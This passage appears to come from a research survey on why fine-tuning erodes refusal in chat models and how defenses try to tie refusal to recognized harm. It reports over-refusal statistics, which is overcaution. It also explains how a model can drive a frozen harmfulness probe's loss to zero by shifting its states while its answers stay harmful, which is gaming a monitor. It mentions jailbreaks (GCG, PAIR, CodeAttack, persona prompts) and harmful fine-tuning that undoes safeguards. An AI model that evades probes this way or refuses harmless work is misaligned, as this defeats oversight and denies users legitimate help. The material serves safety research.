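Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Some correlation with compliance is expected at the template's last token, because a state that leads to a refusal must differ from one that leads to a helpful answer. The reading could simply reflect a decision the model has made in some other way.

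Among LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at this token had already dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, and it ended at 0.45. Harmful compliance had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The early drift could cause the later compliance, but the same weight changes could also produce both, with behavior changing only once the shift is large enough to alter the first word.

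In five of the eight models, the readings of the weakened and unweakened versions had separated by the middle layers, so the drift is not only a last-layer effect of choosing a different word.

### After training on harmful examples

A customer can also train a model to answer harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this training barely changed the harm signal at the request's last token. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and took their measurements at the template's last token instead. Training on a hundred examples brought the models' refusal rates close to zero.

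After that training, the frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, and it still beat the classifier that counts words in 67 of 72 measurements. But with its original threshold, its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72. The scores of all prompts had shifted together, and the further they shifted, the less accurate the threshold became. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts gave an accuracy of 45% to 97% on a test set where two-thirds of the prompts were harmful. Labeling every prompt harmful would score 67% on that set, so even a recalibrated probe at this position is not always useful.

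Lee and colleagues also replaced each damaged model's internal state at one layer with the original model's state for the same prompt, and repeated this for every word of the answer. From a certain depth onward (about the middle of Llama-3.1-8B), this restored refusals, even though the later layers still had their altered weights. Substituting states from an unrelated harmless prompt did not restore refusals.

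Replacing the whole state doesn't show which part of it mattered. When Lee and colleagues wrote only the original refusal direction back into Llama-3.1-8B, few refusals returned. In that model, at least, harmful training had damaged more than a single direction.

### How late in the model the change occurs

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate the change in the final layers. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, using only 25 weight updates. The share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version first trained on 10,000 extra examples of refusals, the share rose from 0% to 59.6%.

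They applied the output head of that second version to its internal states and found that the scores of refusal words still rose in the late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning leaves a refusal signal in place but something else outweighs it.

Copying the original model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This doesn't show where fine-tuning did the damage, because the output head computes that preference from the last-layer state alone. Replacing that state would restore nearly all of the preference whichever layers were damaged.

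Their other evidence is a measure of sharpness, or how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. It uses

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal to request i, and the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of F. In the last layer's MLP, fine-tuning raised it 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. However, this gradient is small when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely, so sharpness could rise as a result of weaker refusals. That wouldn't explain why it fell in the middle layers, so the result may still say something about location.

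Cao and colleagues found that the readings diverge by mid-depth in most models, and Lee and colleagues found that a mid-depth repair can be enough. Both findings suggest that the change begins well before the last layer. Its location could depend on the amount and kind of training, which differed between the studies. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the harmful training, refusal still collapsed, and the depth at which a repair worked moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

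Guo and colleagues also report that starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another with 256. They take this as evidence that the model still represents the harm. But an apology might lead a model to decline any request, so supporting their claim requires the same test on harmless requests. The result is good evidence that the first words strongly influence the rest of the answer, as the shallow view of safety training predicts.

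### Audio models and guard models

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) studied three models that take spoken requests, fine-tuning each on harmless recordings. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. In the two models examined internally, activation along the refusal direction fell in the late layers.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect the harm but stop refusing. Their evidence for detection is that the audio encoder, which turns sound into vectors for the language model, stayed frozen. With the encoder unchanged, the language model receives the same information, but it may no longer recognize that information as harmful. One of the two refusal directions is also fragile, because it is computed from the difference between 519 refused requests and a single accepted one.

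They say that in text models, by contrast, fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. The frozen probe results on 138 text models contradict this.

Fine-tuning may affect guard models differently. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data destroyed the boundary between harmful and benign inputs inside three classifiers built to flag unsafe content. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing, and all its outputs became ambiguous. A measure of similarity between its internal states before and after fine-tuning fell to zero. This damage is far broader than in the chat models, so whether the harm signal survives depends on the model and on how drastic the training is.

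### Testing the theory's assumptions

The most direct way to apply feature-distortion theory to a chat model is to treat the last layer's states as the features and the final linear layer as the head. Fine-tuning would then adapt the head to the customer's data without updating the features of unfamiliar harmful requests to match.

The theory's first assumption is that the head starts far from the right one, but a chat model keeps a head that already produces refusals. With such a head, the theorem doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will do harm, though it doesn't rule it out.

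The LoRA results are a stronger objection. In 120 of Cao and colleagues' 138 models, training changed only the attention matrices, so the head stayed fixed. In the theory's linear model, outputs for unfamiliar inputs can't change if the head is fixed and the features for those inputs stay the same. Yet harmful compliance in one of these models rose by 67 points.

The second assumption is that the training inputs have nothing in common with unfamiliar inputs, so fine-tuning leaves the features of the unfamiliar inputs unchanged. The opposite happened at the template's last token. Harmful requests, which were not in the training data, drifted along the probe's direction, while the scores of harmless requests like those in the training data did not change.

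A possible reason is that the model was already willing to help with harmless requests, so fine-tuning had little to correct there. Any changes it made to the computation shared by harmless and harmful requests also affected the harmful ones, and no training examples reinforced the model's refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Harmful requests and everyday instructions have a lot in common, since both are mostly short commands and both end with the same template tokens. The kernel version of the theory takes this similarity into account and predicts that the most damaging examples are those the network treats most like harmful requests.

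Most of the evidence suggests that some harmless fine-tuning data weaken a model's safeguards more than others. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions did more damage than fine-tuning on math problems. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned an audio model on the quarter of the harmless recordings closest to harmful ones in the model's own encoder, and harmful answers rose to 58%, compared with 5% for a random quarter. In another of their models, the same selection made almost no difference. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related effect, that safeguards weaken more when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training.

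Guo and colleagues' results show that similarity to harmful examples affects how much damage fine-tuning does, but that ordinary examples with little similarity are enough to break refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. Unsafe answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. This also counts against a strict version of the competing objectives explanation, in which a few examples that pull directly against safety cause most of the harm.

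The theory also assumes that each input has one feature vector and one output, but a language model has a vector at every token and produces many words. The request's last token affects those words only through attention, which may be why the harm and length readings both survived at that token and weakened at the template's last token. The single-output assumption also matters because a modest shift in the linear model's features causes only a modest error, while a modest shift at a language model's first word can replace a refusal with a full answer.

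Several of the theory's predictions hold in chat models. A frozen probe can keep working after the behavior is lost, at least at the request's last token. Much of the decline happens early in training, so stopping early only partly prevents it. LoRA produces the same pattern as full fine-tuning. In the weakened versions of Llama-3.1-8B, retention at the template's last token is 0.27 to 0.34 with LoRA and 0.23 to 0.26 with full fine-tuning. Performance on familiar inputs doesn't reveal the problem, so a customer who tests only harmless requests sees nothing wrong.

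A looser mapping explains these successes better. In this mapping, the feature vector is the model's state at the request's last token, and the head is all the computation that turns that state into the first word of the answer. Fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the harm readable in the features but changes the computation that follows, so those features no longer lead to a refusal.

Even then, the cause differs from the one in the theory, where the trouble starts with a poor head and fitting the head before the rest of the network prevents it. In a chat model, the computation from request to refusal already worked well when the customer's training began, and nothing in the new data reinforced it. Fitting the head first would not change that, but training examples or penalties that keep refusal tied to the harm signal might.

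## Training that ties refusal to the recognition of harm

Several research groups try to train models so that activity along the harmfulness direction causes refusal, and still does after later fine-tuning.

Suppose that a model's harm and refusal readings are both high on every harmful training request. The refusal reading may depend on the harm reading, or each may respond separately to words such as "bomb". The steering test that Kompella and Mahajan ran on Sarvam-30B can tell these cases apart. It measures

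D = (rise in refusals after adding the harmfulness direction) − (rise after adding a random direction of the same size)

For the harmful requests that Sarvam-30B had previously answered, D was about 52 points. A training method strengthens the connection if it increases D.

The angle between the harm and refusal directions can't replace this test, because a layer can read from one direction and write to another at right angles to it. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of only 0.16 between the two in gpt-oss, but directions this far apart can still be connected, as they were in Sarvam-30B.

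### HARC: raising both readings together

*HARC*, a training method published in July 2026, uses four directions. The harmfulness direction at the request's last token and the refusal direction at the template's last token come from the prompt. The other two come from the answer, with states averaged over its first 32 tokens. The answer's harm direction is the average state for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and its refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. To get harmful answers from models that refuse, the researchers removed the refusal direction during generation.

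They included the answer because some jailbreaks hide the harm in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to play an unrestricted persona raised the harm reading but not the refusal reading, and hiding the request in code (CodeAttack) raised neither. While the model wrote its answer, the harm reading was high for the persona attack and moderate for CodeAttack. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes. But a direction computed from answers about bombs and Roman history may partly track subject matter.

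A third attack, PAIR, uses another model to reword the request. Successful PAIR prompts lowered the harm reading but raised the refusal reading, and the model complied anyway. So a high refusal reading in the layer examined was not enough to cause a refusal, which casts doubt on a method that works by raising that reading.

HARC measures each prompt reading as a cosine, p_harm for harm and p_ref for refusal. For a harmful request, the loss is

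L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the margin that both readings should reach. With m = 0.4, p_harm = 0.5 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is max(0, −0.1) + max(0, 0.3) = 0.3. The harm reading is already above the margin, so the whole loss comes from the refusal term. With the researchers' own margin of 0.5, the loss would be 0.4, again all from refusal.

For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which is zero only if neither reading is positive. Similar losses apply to the two answer directions.

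The refusal term in this example would still be 0.3 if p_harm were 0.9 or −0.5, because each term depends only on its own reading. The loss rewards high refusal readings on harmful training requests regardless of whether the model produces them by using its harm signal or by reacting to something else, such as alarming words.

The full objective adds two more terms:

L_total = L_prompt + L_answer + 10·L_KL + L_refusal

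L_KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests have moved from the original model's. Its large weight protects the model's general abilities. L_refusal is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on written refusals of harmful requests.

Training updates only a LoRA correction, which has about 84 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, or 1% of the model's size. The directions stay fixed within each training step, but every 200 steps the researchers compute new ones and blend them with the old, because training shifts the states that the directions describe. The losses on the readings apply to at most four layers, chosen because harm and refusal are most distinct there. The LoRA correction can change a state in any direction, although the paper describes the intervention as confined to the harm and refusal directions. Preserving everything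 else therefore depends in large part on the KL term.

### How well HARC works

The researchers tested HARC on four kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and they rescaled the average to 0–1. Their "attack success rate" is therefore an average severity, and a score of 0.25 could mean that every answer was a warning or harmless generality rated 2. The preference training in the table used pairs of safe and unsafe answers.

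| Model and training | Harmfulness score | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Fine-tuned on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on refusals | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
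| HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.260 | 5.7% | 0.711 |

HARC made both models safer and also reduced how often they refused harmless XSTest requests. Ordinary refusal training did not achieve both. HARC caused more unnecessary refusals in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's harmfulness score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but its refusal rate on harmless requests from a second collection, CoCoNot, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

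The ablations, which leave out parts of the objective, show how much of the gain comes from the losses on the readings. These scores average three of the four attacks:

| Training objective | Llama harmfulness | Llama XSTest refusals | Qwen harmfulness | Qwen XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Written refusals and KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
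| The same, plus prompt readings | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus answer readings | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Everything | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Written refusals and the KL term account for about 70% of the improvement in Llama and 50% in Qwen, and the losses on the readings account for the rest. Using both positions is no safer on average than using the prompt alone, but it produces the fewest refusals of harmless requests.

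None of these versions raises only the refusal reading. If such a version worked equally well, the harm reading would be contributing nothing.

CodeAttack was the hardest attack to stop, with scores of 0.290 in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen after training. The paper's explanation is that the loss has almost no gradient when a state is at right angles to both directions. For a cosine, the opposite is true. With θ as the angle between the state h and the direction, the length of the gradient is

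sin θ / ‖h‖

which is greatest at right angles. A simpler explanation is that training used ordinary harmful requests, and its effects carried over to attacks whose internal states resemble those requests. CodeAttack's states resemble those of harmless ones.

After training, the harm and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers and those above. But the researchers did not push the trained models along the harm direction alone and count refusals, so they have not shown that D increased. The greater similarity also complicates that test, because pushing along the harm direction would now push partly along the refusal direction. A fair test would first remove the component that the two directions share.

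HARC's effect is also easy to undo. Training the protected Llama model on about 160 harmful examples returned it to its original behavior, and the effect of ordinary refusal training disappeared about as quickly. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that moves a model's states on harmful content away from their original values, remained partly effective until about 400 examples. HARC has not been tested against later fine-tuning on harmless data, which is more common.

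### LLM-VA: writing the dependence into the weights

*LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights by formula instead of by gradient descent. In each layer, linear classifiers find an answer vector, which reflects whether the model will respond, and a benign vector, which reflects whether it represents the request as safe. The method selects the layers most relevant to safety, then repeatedly makes the smallest weight changes that align the answer vector with the benign vector.

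A simplified example shows how a weight change can create a dependence. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, and suppose that an input direction u should produce the output t. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

ΔW = (t − Wu)uᵀ / ‖u‖²

Suppose a state has only two numbers, a benign reading b and an answer reading a, and W initially copies both. With u = (1, 0) and t = (1, 1), the change keeps b the same and replaces a with a + b. A harmful request with b = −2 and a = 1.5 now has an answer reading of −0.5, so the model declines. A harmless request that the model used to refuse, with b = 2 and a = −1, now has an answer reading of 1, so the model responds.

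This is how one edit can reduce both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests, whereas pushing every answer toward refusal reduces harmful compliance but increases refusals of harmless requests. But the edit depends on an accurate benign reading. If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look benign, the model becomes more willing to answer it than it was before the edit.

Zhang and colleagues report that, across 12 models, their edit achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 11.45% higher than the best alternative's and preserved 95.92% of the models' usefulness. They say the edit makes a model's willingness to respond causally dependent on its safety assessment. This is true by construction in the two-number example, but later layers in a real model can weaken or reverse the effect. The F1 score can't establish the dependence either, because it measures how well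 the edited models behave. Zhang and colleagues also identify the near-right angle between the two vectors as the root cause of both kinds of error, but Sarvam-30B is a counterexample to the general principle.

### What adversarial training does to the connection

Developers can also train a model on jailbreaks and hope that it learns on its own to refuse when it recognizes harm. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced one such method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Throughout training, it updates a pool of attack prompts with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply. One loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer that the attack is meant to produce, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and a third preserves the model's ability to hold ordinary conversations.

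Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed a Mistral-7B model through 500 steps of this training. They tested it with one fixed set of attacks and with new GCG attacks made for each version of the model:

| Training step | Fixed attacks that succeeded | New attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Harmless requests answered helpfully |
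|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

The last column comes from a small check with 60 other requests. At step 50, the model looks perfectly safe because it refuses everything. As it becomes more useful, the attacks begin to work again. Ordinary fine-tuning on conversations made the same starting model far more vulnerable, and fixed attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time at step 500.

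Lan and colleagues also removed the three main directions that contrast harmful with harmless requests at one layer. At step 500, this raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 22.8% to 96.8% and cut successful attacks to zero. Removing a refusal direction usually has the opposite effect. The layer selected at that step was the first, where states still mostly reflect individual words, so the removal may have damaged the model's reading of the request and left only the refusal it had learned in training. At step 50, the same operation produced only empty or nonsensical answers.

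Lan and colleagues did not separate harm from refusal, but another 2026 analysis of Mistral-7B did. It measured how strongly the two signals were coupled during R2D2 and ordinary fine-tuning. Early in R2D2, the coupling was strong and the model resisted attacks, but it also refused harmless requests, so strong coupling evidently did not mean that it refused selectively. The coupling weakened as the model became more useful and more vulnerable. Ordinary fine-tuning also ended with weak coupling, but it left the model much less resistant to attack than R2D2 did, so the measure doesn't predict safety across training methods.

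That analysis also altered the harm and refusal signals in several existing chat models. Changing the refusal signal allowed more blocked attacks to succeed again than changing the harm signal did. In the Mistral models, the interventions had more effect than comparable control directions, but they did not establish that harm and refusal work through independent pathways.

Training on adversarial examples can instead tie refusal to the form of a request. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial harmful prompts reduced the rate of successful attacks on one benchmark from 11.5% to 2–3%. But the model also refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, up from 20–22%, and 32–36% of ordinary harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. The increase for harmless jailbreak-style prompts suggests that harm alone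 did not trigger the new refusals.

### Restricting what later training can change

A customer's fine-tuning can weaken the connection a developer has built between recognizing harm and refusing, so other methods restrict that training. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) begins by measuring the damage from training Llama-3.1-8B on only ten harmful examples. The model's internal states on harmful requests moved away from a small group of refusal directions, and the directions rotated. Attacks succeeded more often as this happened.

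Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its hidden states. It adds a penalty on the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions:

L_geom = average of ‖P(h_edited − h)‖²

P keeps only the component of an edit along the refusal directions. For example, if an edit had two coordinates and the second were the refusal direction, the penalty would be 0.16 for an edit of (0.3, −0.4) and zero for an edit of (0.5, 0).

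The penalty applies to the customer's own training data, which may contain no harmful requests. It can still protect refusals of harmful requests because of the form of the edits:

edit(h) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with only a few rows, so every edit is a combination of those rows. If the training requests are varied enough and the penalty reaches zero on all of them, the rows have no component along the refusal directions, so no edit can have one either, even on an unfamiliar harmful request.

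This argument covers only the edited layer. An edit outside the refusal directions can still change what later layers compute, including whether they produce a refusal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that attacks succeeded about as often as on the original models, and that performance on the customer's task was competitive.

Du and colleagues proposed a related projection constraint, called ProCon, in 2025. It penalizes movement of the hidden states along the original refusal direction during fine-tuning. The simplest penalty of this type is (h_new·r − h_old·r)², where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and h_old and h_new are the hidden state before and during fine-tuning. This penalty does not restrict movement at right angles to r.

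Both methods assume that a model can learn the task without changing its refusal behavior. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* challenges that assumption. If a task requires changes along the refusal directions, the customer has to give up some performance or some safety.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, found evidence of such a conflict. They compared the weight changes that improve Llama-2 on Alpaca with those that make harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 across many layers and stages of training, which is a large overlap for vectors with so many dimensions. The overlap probably arises partly because helpful and harmful answers both begin by complying with the request. This explanation is consistent with the way training on everyday instructions weakens refusal.

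The "probe" in the method is a small vector added to the hidden states during training, not a classifier. Each round first adjusts this vector, using safe and harmful answers to the same requests to find the directions that affect safety. It then updates the model's weights on the customer's task with the vector in place, so that the update is less likely to move the weights toward harmful answers.

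The harmful score averaged 23.1% across three models, compared with 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.5% before any fine-tuning. Preserving the original safeguards alone would have left the score near 32.5%, so the safety examples must also have taught the models something new. The method requires more computation per training step and a supply of harmful answers.

### Replaying safety examples

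The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into the customer's data, which is called replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two things that replay can teach: what to answer, and how to stay close to the original model. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn (writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. To each task they added the same 500 safety examples, 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. The loss was

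L = L_task + β·L_answers + α·L_scores

L_answers trains the model to reproduce the supplied answers. L_scores penalizes squared differences between the model's scores for each possible next token and the original model's. Setting α or β to zero removes the term it multiplies.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused | Cosine with original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
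| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 |
| Replay with original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.960 |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 |
| Replay with original scores | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 |
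| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.992 |

Replay with supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the OR-Bench requests, which sound alarming but are harmless. Replay with the original scores kept each model close to its starting behavior, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Performance on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a customer who checked only that would not notice the extra refusals.

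The choice of examples may explain part of this over-refusal. The harmful requests in the replay set were all plainly worded, while the harmless ones were all written in the style of jailbreaks. A model could therefore fit them by refusing any plainly worded request that sounds alarming. OR-Bench requests would trigger this shortcut, which is the reverse of the one in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. A replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced Mistral's OR-Bench refusals by 11 to 15 points, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. Testing the explanation would require a set with harmful and harmless requests in both styles.

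The last column of the table is a problem for methods that protect the original refusal direction. In Llama, the direction stayed closer to the original after training on tasks alone than after replay with supplied answers, yet the model trained on tasks alone answered 38.3% of harmful requests and the replay model answered 1.2%. Preserving the direction was neither necessary for refusal nor a reliable sign of it. When replay used the original scores, however, the direction was preserved and behavior stayed stable, so constraining the direction might still help a developer whose original model was already satisfactory.

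Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then removed each trained model's own refusal direction. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after replay with the original scores, but only 6% after replay with supplied answers. Llama had evidently learned from the supplied answers to refuse through some mechanism that this direction doesn't capture. In Mistral, the difference was smaller, at 32% and 19% respectively.

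SafeReAct starts from a model that has lost some of its safeguards through reasoning training. It treats the lost refusals as masked rather than erased, and tries to reactivate them. The results in *Self-Jailbreaking* make this plausible, since the reasoning models tested there still recognized nearly all the harmful prompts when asked. But a model could still recognize harm after losing the link between recognition and refusal. Training would then have to build a new link, because there would be nothing to reactivate.

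### Constraints, costs and the harm signal

The methods differ most in what their training objectives constrain:

| Method | What it constrains | Main benefit | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HARC* | Harm and refusal readings | Fewer successful jailbreaks, few extra refusals in small models | About 160 harmful examples undo it |
| *LLM-VA* | Weights that link the benign and answer vectors | Can correct both kinds of error at once | Depends on an accurate benign reading |
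| R2D2 | Answers to constantly updated attacks | Strong early resistance | Refuses harmless requests, then weakens |
| *RefusalGuard* and ProCon | Changes along refusal directions | Leave other directions free for the task | Refusal can change by other routes |
| Safety-aware probing | Weight updates that favor harmful answers | Safer than the original models on average | More computation, needs harmful answers |
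| Replay with supplied answers | Answers to stored requests | Almost no harmful compliance | Many refusals of harmless requests |
| Replay with original scores | Distance from the original model | Largely prevents the decline | Preserves existing faults |

Only HARC and LLM-VA include a signal for harm or safety in what they optimize. The other methods act on refusals, answers or the original model's outputs, so they could preserve refusal without keeping it dependent on recognized harm. The removal tests by Lan and colleagues and by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't settle whether the dependence remains, because they change directions used to control refusal and don't isolate harm. The analysis of coupling under R2D2 did change the harm signal separately, but that signal had less influence than the refusal signal. HARC was designed to create the dependence. Running the same experiment on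 it would need only a set of harmless requests and the trained models, which Microsoft has released.

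## Training on a model's own detection of harm

*HARC* raises a model's harm and refusal readings on harmful requests. Other methods use a probe, or the model's own stated verdict, to identify harmful answers, then train the model to make such answers less likely.

### A probe's score as the loss

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* starts from chat models that don't refuse, so any safe behavior has to come from the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives detailed results for the same design. Its two starting models are Llama 3 8B Instruct with the refusal direction removed and an early Mistral 7B chat model that never had refusal training.

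The researchers first fit a probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. It reads the model's states over the answer, so it detects harm in what the model is writing and not in the request. At each training step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests, the probe scores every token of the answers, and a LoRA update lowers

L = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β·L_KL

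Here z(h) = w·h + b is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text. A token that scores 2 contributes 3 to the average, and a token that scores −1 or below contributes nothing. As in *HARC*, the KL anchor L_KL keeps the model close to its starting behavior on ordinary harmless exchanges. The loss includes no term for refusal and no examples of good answers.

The three regimes differ in what happens to the probe after each model update. A frozen probe stays the same, a retrained probe continues training from its current weights, and a reinitialized probe is trained from scratch. The retrained and reinitialized probes both use the same 1,500 labeled answers, processed by the current version of the model.

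### How a model escapes a frozen probe

Suppose h has two numbers, w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Harmful answers have states near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0), so each harmful token has a loss of 3. The model can reduce this loss to zero by adding (−4, 0) to every state. Harmful answers then score −2 and harmless ones −6. The two groups are as far apart as before, and the text need not change if later layers compensate for the shift. In general, subtracting c·w from every state lowers every score by c‖w‖² without changing the differences between scores.

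A refitted probe would move its boundary to −4, halfway between the groups. Harmful answers would again score 2, and the loss would return to 3. Shifting both groups together therefore lowers the loss only until the probe is refitted. To keep the loss low, the model has to write answers whose states resemble those of the labeled harmless answers, or stop representing harmful and harmless text differently.

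The measurements match this account. With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero while the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers drifted down together until the harmful ones fell below the boundary. The refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the representation changed direction as well as shifting.

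These are the harmfulness scores on 40 requests that the researchers had not used to choose the models. In the last column, the attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer:

| Model and training | Plain requests | GCG attack | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Retrained probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Reinitialized probe | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
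| Llama, refusal removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Retrained probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Reinitialized probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama, original chat model | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The GCG attack is a weak test here because it made both starting models' answers less harmful than plain requests did. The supplied opening is a more informative test. It defeats the original Llama, whose safety depends heavily on its first words, but has little effect on the models trained with refitted probes. Preference training on 750 pairs of answers lowered Mistral's score to 0.15 on plain requests but only to 0.66 with a supplied opening.

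### What the models do instead of refusing

The models trained with retrained probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially flavorful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a script to hijack a computer and mine cryptocurrency, it wrote code that looked plausible but left out the hijacking. A request about counterfeit money produced reflections on the beauty of nature. Some answers opened with enthusiasm for the harmful topic and then gave safe advice.

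A large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, such as a numbered list with nothing after the numbers. Such text is rated as having very little harm. The models refused at most 6% of harmless XSTest requests, but counting refusals could miss harmless requests that these models misread or answer with nonsense.

The new behavior doesn't seem to depend on the usual refusal direction. Removing that direction raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with retrained probes by no more than 0.07.

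Further fine-tuning undid the training almost completely. After 400 harmless conversations, the score of one of the probe-trained Llama models rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original chat model's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. This may be because the safe behavior depends on a small LoRA correction to a model that otherwise complies, but the researchers did not test this. Ordinary refusal training was much more durable in this test, which matters to developers whose customers will fine-tune the model.

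The same method worked more cleanly for honesty. After training with deception probes, Qwen3-14B contradicted its stated beliefs less often under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe, and its answers stayed coherent. An honest answer to a misleading request is usually easy to find, which may be why the loss did not need to specify one.

### Asking for a verdict first

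A model can also state in words whether a request is harmful. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) use this ability without any training. Their method, self-aware guard enhancement (SAGE), puts two instructions before the user's request. The first is to check the content for harm, however innocent its presentation, and then check whether the task itself hides a harmful request. The second is to refuse with a specific reason if the model finds harm, and otherwise to help.

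Across seven kinds of jailbreak, SAGE cut the average attack success rate from 67% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 57% to 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 74% to 5% in Gemma 2 9B. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, which slightly overstates SAGE's effect because its instructions supply such a phrase. But GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings also fell, with Llama's dropping from 3.20 to 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. General answer quality dropped by 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 5.

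The models could evidently recognize harm and refuse, and needed only to write down their verdict before answering. This fits the policy experiments, in which a written BLOCK influenced a model's choice of action far more than the internal state behind it did. The protection lasts only while the instructions are in the prompt.

### Rewarding answers that the model itself calls safe

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, use the model's verdicts as a reward, so that it no longer needs the extra instructions:

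1. Take a harmful or harmless request, either plain or wrapped in one of four jailbreaks.
2. Let the current model write eight responses.
3. Ask the same model whether the request is harmful, whether each response is harmful, and whether each response is appropriate.
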